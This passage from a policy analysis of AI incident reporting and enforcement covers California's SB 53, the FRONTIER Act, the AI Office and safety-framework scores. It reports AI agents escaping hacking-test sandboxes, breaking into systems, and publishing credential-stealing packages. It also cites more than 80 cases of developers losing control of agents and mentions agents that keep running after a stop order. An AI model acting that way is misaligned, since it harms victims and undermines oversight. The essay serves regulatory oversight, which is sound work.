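OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office. But according to the Institute for Law & AI, it did not report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded the public software repository RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

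### What a better reporting rule would cover

California may soon widen its definition. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters reported that the resulting November recommendations would expand reporting and shorten its deadline to 48 hours.

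The Institute for Law & AI wants California to require a report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is harmed. Such events are a better test than "materially increased" risk because a company can see whether they happened. The institute would also extend the duty to all of a frontier developer's models. Public information does not show whether the research model behind most of the break-in exceeded 10^26 operations. If it did not, a better definition of loss of control alone would not cover that model.

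Both American definitions also cover terrorist misuse poorly. Suppose a chatbot helps a group make a nerve agent and the police arrest the group before it attacks. Because the case involves no harm, theft of weights, loss of control or deception by the model, neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would require a report. Yet a regulator concerned about terrorism would most want to study this kind of near miss. The institute's proposal would fill the gap by covering near misses and anything else the developer thinks is material to public safety.

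Wider reporting would take developers little time. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each report took 20 hours, 80 reports would take 1,600 hours, which is less than one employee's working year. The agency's job would be harder, because several developers could send it hundreds of reports. It could ask for a brief notice of minor escapes and a full account only of serious ones.

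Companies may also fear that a report will become evidence against them. American aviation officials waive penalties for most accidental violations that pilots promptly report to a confidential system run by NASA. An AI regulator could similarly protect companies that report promptly, while still punishing those that ignore repeated warnings.

### Enforcement so far

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026, but under older laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair competition, partly by making misleading statements about its safeguards. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

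The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though the court could count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI's profits from the conduct and an order to change its practices, which probably matter more than the penalties. The 80 cases are ones the company disclosed, and not all are cyberattacks.

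OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published. Those reports describe the break-in with unusual candor but leave the state's questions about the other incidents unanswered. No court has ruled on the claims.

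The suit shows that a state can act on an incident that its frontier AI law may not cover. But litigation is slow, and a company may not learn what the law required until years after the incident.

SB 53 has led to at least one public accusation. Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the group cannot take the matter to court itself.

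In Europe, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission has said it will focus on monitoring whether companies that signed the code follow it. Much of this supervision is confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the AI Office is effective or idle. It could help by publishing each year how many documents it requested, how many models it tested, and how often a developer changed a model as a result.

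### Scoring the safety frameworks

Independent scores are a useful check on the plans that developers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so most could improve a great deal by copying what others already do.

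All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. For loss of control, they tended to describe research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use. Some had also weakened their commitments without a clear justification. More recently, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found similar problems. It urged one developer to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments" and Meta to make its thresholds measurable.

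A company with a low score is not necessarily careless. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written promises, which may differ from what they do, and some of the scoring was subjective. AI companies also have far less experience of managing such risks than airlines do. But the scores are a good baseline because they date from just before SB 53 took effect. If the median were still 18 per cent under the same criteria in 2027, legislators would have reason to doubt that disclosure alone improves the plans. A higher median would be encouraging, but companies can raise their scores by writing better documents, so a regulator would also want to see better test results.

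### Annual reviews and expiry dates

SB 53 requires several yearly reports, starting on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must summarise the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both summaries will be anonymised, so if most incidents came from one company, the public might not find out.

The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. The break-in showed that this definition was inadequate, and Newsom had to order a separate review to address it. The law also doesn't require anyone to assess whether it has reduced the danger or what it has cost. The legislature could fix both omissions by asking for an independent evaluation every two years.

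The thresholds need more flexibility too. The expert report that preceded SB 53 recommended considering a model's capabilities and how many commercial users it has, as well as computing power, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Officials could only raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, so they could not lower them if the rule covered too few companies.

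The bill's yearly report on auditors' independence could also reveal whether auditors depend too heavily on the developers they audit. It would be most useful if the Government Accountability Office examined how much of each auditor's income came from one client, whether developers changed auditors after a critical finding, and how often government testers reached the same conclusions as the auditors.

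SB 53 has no expiry date. An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the law, which is valuable when a technology changes this quickly, but they may fail to renew a rule that works. The US programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023, days after the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, because a senator blocked quick approval. Expiry dates therefore suit burdensome restrictions, such as a waiting period before training, better than less demanding duties such as incident reporting, for which a compulsory review is enough.

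Federal legislators should also be careful about when state laws stop applying. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that if a federal law displaced state laws immediately, there might be no working rules until the federal system was ready.

### Signs of failure

Companies that do only the legal minimum can be hard to spot because their paperwork is in order. SB 53 requires developers to summarize the risks of internal use, but the summaries cover only the assessments they choose to make. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly. A regulator should be suspicious if the summaries get shorter while the models get more capable, or if it keeps learning of incidents from victims rather than developers.

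Long backlogs, and incident reports that officials never ask about, would suggest that an agency lacks staff or authority. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary to write most of the rules within 180 days, but it authorises no money for the office. An earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the existing federal testing centre. In California, Attorney General Bonta announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Those hires would help with lawsuits, but the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, and SB 53 gives it no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

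A threshold is out of date if a model it exempts is as capable as models the law covers. Officials can check for this by running the same tests each year on a few models just below the threshold, including open-weight ones.

The risk of writing rules around a single incident is especially high now. Since July, legislators have known a lot about agents that escape from hacking tests, and a law based on that experience could require excellent sandboxes but neglect biological misuse or agents already at work inside companies. Before adopting a new rule, legislators could test it against several different hypothetical incidents, including the nerve agent plot above.

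### When to tighten or relax a rule

A regulator should decide in advance which results would change its mind, because companies and campaigners will each find something in the data to support their position.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Controlled trials show that people can do much more with a released model than without it | Require stronger safeguards for that kind of weapon |
| Developers miss many planted escapes, or an agent keeps running after an order to stop | Restrict what agents can connect to until monitoring improves |
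| Exempt models match covered ones in dangerous abilities | Extend the rule to them |
| Safeguards block many harmless requests, and narrower ones protect equally well in trials | Allow the narrower safeguards |
| Two duties produce the same information | Drop one |
| Long reviews find nothing that short ones miss | Shorten the reviews |

A review that never leads to a change in any model may be useless, or developers may be fixing problems beforehand because they know it is coming. The regulator can find out by reviewing only a random sample of releases, without telling developers in advance which ones it will choose. If models outside the sample are no worse than those in it, reviewing every release was probably unnecessary.

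This kind of trial suits closed models, which developers can withdraw, but not open-weight releases. For open-weight releases, a regulator should accept weaker evidence for tightening the rules and relax them only when trials with skilled users show that the model adds little to what an attacker already has.
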